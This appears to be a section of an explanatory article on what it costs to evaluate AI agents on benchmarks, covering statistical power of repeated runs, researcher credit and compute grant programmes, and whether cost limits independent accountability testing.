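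Some research benchmarks are cheap to run but have few tasks. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, one pass through METR's RE-Bench, in which agents do machine learning research, takes 56 to 336 hours of H100 GPU time, or $140 to $840, and covers only seven tasks. ResearchGym, which asks agents to beat the results of published papers, has five main tasks and limits agents to $10 of model use per task. Three passes cost $540 to $1,260, including GPU time. Either benchmark can show that an agent does well on a particular research problem, but neither has enough tasks to rank two similar agents on research in general.

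### The price of repeated runs

Detecting a 2-point difference between two agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes nine full runs per agent. That is 9,000 task attempts in total, which cost about $16,600 at $1.84 each. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 full runs per agent and costs about $66,000. At Kimi K3's price, the two comparisons would cost about $5,000 and $20,000.

For a claim about coding tasks in general, however, the larger design would cost up to $50,000 more and lower the detectable difference between two different models by only half a point.

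*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running every combination of model and benchmark eight times would raise HAL's bill from $40,000 to roughly $320,000, and calls the result "statistically credible". That depends on the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks, so the smallest difference that one run of each agent can detect is about 20 points. Eight runs each would reduce this to about 11 points if the comparison is meant to cover similar tasks in general, assuming the same ratio of data noise to prediction noise, and to about 6 points if it covers only those 50 tasks. Most neighbouring agents on such a leaderboard would still be indistinguishable.

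Eight runs make more sense for measuring consistency. The article cites a τ-bench result in which an agent succeeded on 60% of single attempts but succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25% of tasks. Estimating the 25% figure directly takes at least eight attempts per task. Repeated measurement also reduces the number of models that can be evaluated. HAL has paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability, and a fixed budget covers only an eighth as many models if each is run eight times.

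An evaluator could also repeat runs only for the leading models. If all nine models cost the same and only the best three got eight runs each, HAL's bill would rise to about $133,000 instead of $320,000. The evaluator should leave the first run out when comparing the finalists, because it was used to choose them and models that got lucky on it were more likely to be picked.

### What researchers can get

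The standard grants for outside researchers are small. Anthropic offers $1,000 in API credits, which pay for automated access to a model, and gives more only in rare cases, according to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). The programme covers only research on AI safety and alignment, and sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits for work on topics such as alignment, misuse and the social effects of AI, according to its *Researcher Access Program application*. These credits expire after 12 months and can't be renewed. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* still listed the programme among OpenAI's offers in the summer of 2026.

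$1,000 buys about 14,000 answers at $0.07 each, enough for 70 passes through GPQA-Diamond. At $1.84 per task attempt, it buys just over one pass through SWE-bench Verified with one agent. A company's credits cover only its own models, so a researcher who wants to compare a Claude agent with a GPT agent needs a grant from each company.

Google's support is harder to assess because *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* doesn't state how much credit an academic can expect, though it lists evaluations and benchmarks first among the areas Google wants to support. Under 2024 terms, Google also gave faculty and postdoctoral researchers up to $5,000 in cloud credits and PhD students up to $1,000.

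Larger sums are usually restricted to a narrower purpose or a particular institution. Anthropic's AI for Science programme offered up to $20,000 in API credits for scientific projects, according to UBC ARC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Google Cloud Credit Grants* offered researchers up to $100,000 in a round that closed in September 2026. crypto.news' *OpenAI launches paid safety fellowship* (2026) reports that each fellow receives about $15,000 a month in computing, or roughly $70,000 over five months. Safety evaluation is one of the fellowship's priorities, so a fellow could run most of the coding-agent designs described above.

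The biggest free offer is of little use for running benchmarks. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI promises 100,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex through 2027. The programme is for people who use AI to study other subjects, and the announcement mentions no API credits. Putting thousands of benchmark questions to a chat product would be impractical, and the product's built-in instructions and tools could affect the answers.

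Public computing schemes are more generous. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) has supported over 800 research projects since its pilot began in 2024, according to the National Science Foundation, which coordinates it. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarking existing models among the example uses and OpenAI and Anthropic among the providers. Researchers must work in the US and use their allocation within 12 months. In 2024, the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on requests, although the committee that matches projects to providers may reduce the amount.

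NAIRR applicants have to estimate their needs in GPU-hours, tokens or dollars, and Dahan and colleagues say that proposals commonly fail to show the calculation. A power calculation provides much of what is missing. If a pilot shows that running an agent on one task costs $1.84, and the group needs to run two agents nine times each on 500 tasks, the request is for about $16,600.

UKRI, the UK's public research funder, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours through a route with a light-touch review. At $2.50 an hour, the Hugging Face article's rate for an H100, the full allocation is worth $25,000. It would cover nine full runs of two open-weight agents if each agent run took no more than 1.1 GPU-hours. Alternatively, it would cover 11 training seeds for each of two methods, the number that Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed but couldn't afford, if training and testing each model took no more than about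 450 GPU-hours. The scheme provides no money, so it can't pay for a commercial model's API. A larger route offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, but that round closed in January 2026.

### Is cost a barrier to accountability?

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach a technical limit when they test leading agents. If only AI companies can afford reliable results, independent checks on their products will be partial or absent. The article connects this to an older "compute divide" in training, where industry models in 2021 were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. A group that can fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters may now be unable to afford the benchmarks that its field takes seriously.

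The article supports its claim with the prices of evaluations. It compares one price with a graduate student's annual travel budget but gives no figures for what research groups can spend. The credit programmes are better evidence, since a standard $1,000 grant covers less than half the cost of the most expensive GAIA run, or about two of the 20 papers in PaperBench.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that benchmarks that can accurately measure models' security skills are becoming prohibitively expensive because larger tests use more computing. Some professional testers also said they had only days, not weeks, to study a model before its release. More money would not fully solve the shortage of time, because testers can run ten attempts at a long task in parallel but still have to wait for each attempt to finish.

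Cottier's argument for measuring abilities while they are still expensive is also about timing, because an evaluation done after the price has fallen leaves no time to prepare. Academic grants are poorly suited to this because they can take months. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, then takes four to six weeks to add the credits. NAIRR can take three months to decide on a full proposal and up to three more weeks to set up access, although it reviews smaller start-up requests within two weeks.

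For many research questions, however, waiting does no harm. If the price of reaching a given score keeps falling by a factor of five to ten each year, a $66,000 comparison will cost about $7,000 to $13,000 next year with newer models of the same ability. A researcher comparing two scaffolds can often use those models, but one who wants to know what the newest model can do has to pay today's price.

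A warning about a new ability may need little statistical precision, since one success can establish it. Detecting a large gap between agents also takes few runs. Ruling out an ability is much harder. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, the upper 95% limit on its success rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 failures. This costs about $550 at $1.84 per attempt, but more than $140,000 at PaperBench's price. At least for long tasks, cost is therefore a greater obstacle to showing that a model is safe than to showing that it is dangerous.

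The study by Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm is the best evidence that academics can do rigorous work on agents. At HAL's average price, their 60,000 agent runs would have cost about $110,000. They ran two of their three models themselves, for 40,000 of the runs, and used Mistral's API for the third. But they also had support from WASP, a research programme funded by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, and some of their computing came from Sweden's national academic infrastructure. They concede that the cost of repeated runs is a valid concern for groups with few GPUs, "in particular in academic settings like ours", but argue that decisions based on noisy results cost more in the long run.

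Their example is only a partial answer to the accountability argument. A university can run an open-weight model on its own machines as often as its compute allocation allows, which is enough to study training methods, scaffolds and evaluation itself. It can't do this with a closed model, because the developer controls both access and price. The barrier is therefore highest for independent tests of closed models on long tasks, and these tests matter most for holding developers to account.

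### Which comparisons are affordable

The table groups some typical comparisons by who could pay for them. The boundaries are judgements. A few small grants cover about $5,000, and few academic credit schemes go beyond $20,000. Where the cost is a range, the lower figure uses the cheaper of the two prices given earlier for maths answers or agent runs. Detectable differences are in points, with every task scored as a pass or a fail.

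| Comparison | Cost | Detectable on these tasks | Detectable on similar tasks | Within reach of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reasoning models, GPQA-Diamond, ten answers per question | $280–$870 | 2.8 | 5.3 | One group |
| Two coding agents, SWE-bench Verified, two full runs each | $1,100–$3,700 | 4.2 | 5.1 | One group |
| Two coding agents, SWE-bench Verified, nine full runs each | $5,000–$16,600 | 2.0 | 3.6 | Several groups together |
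| Two agents, MLE-bench, one full run each | $11,000 | 14 | 16 | Several groups together |
| Two agents, PaperBench, one full run each | $19,000 | 28 | 31 | Several groups together |
| Two coding agents, SWE-bench Verified, 36 full runs each | $20,000–$66,000 | 1.0 | 3.1 | A large sponsor |
| Six agents, MLE-bench, three full runs each | $100,000 | 8 | 11 | A large sponsor |
| Six agents, PaperBench, three full runs each | $171,000 | 16 | 21 | A large sponsor |

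Comparing six agents involves 15 pairs, and the table doesn't correct for this. With a Bonferroni correction, the smallest detectable difference on MLE-bench rises from 11 points to about 15 for similar tasks, even after $100,000 of spending.

A group with its own GPUs or a public allocation can run some of these comparisons on a smaller cash budget than the table lists, as long as the models are open-weight. This matters most for benchmarks that train models from scratch. The full set of baselines for the physics collection The Well takes 3,840 H100-hours. Renting that time would cost about $9,600, but a 10,000-hour allocation on comparable hardware would cover the full set twice.

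Pooling works well for repeated runs because they are easy to divide among groups. Nine groups could each make one full run of both agents for $560 to $1,840, then publish the result of every attempt. Together they would have the nine-run design only if they all used the same model versions, scaffold and resource limits. Because each group would run both agents, any remaining difference between the groups' systems would affect both scores and partly cancel in the comparison.
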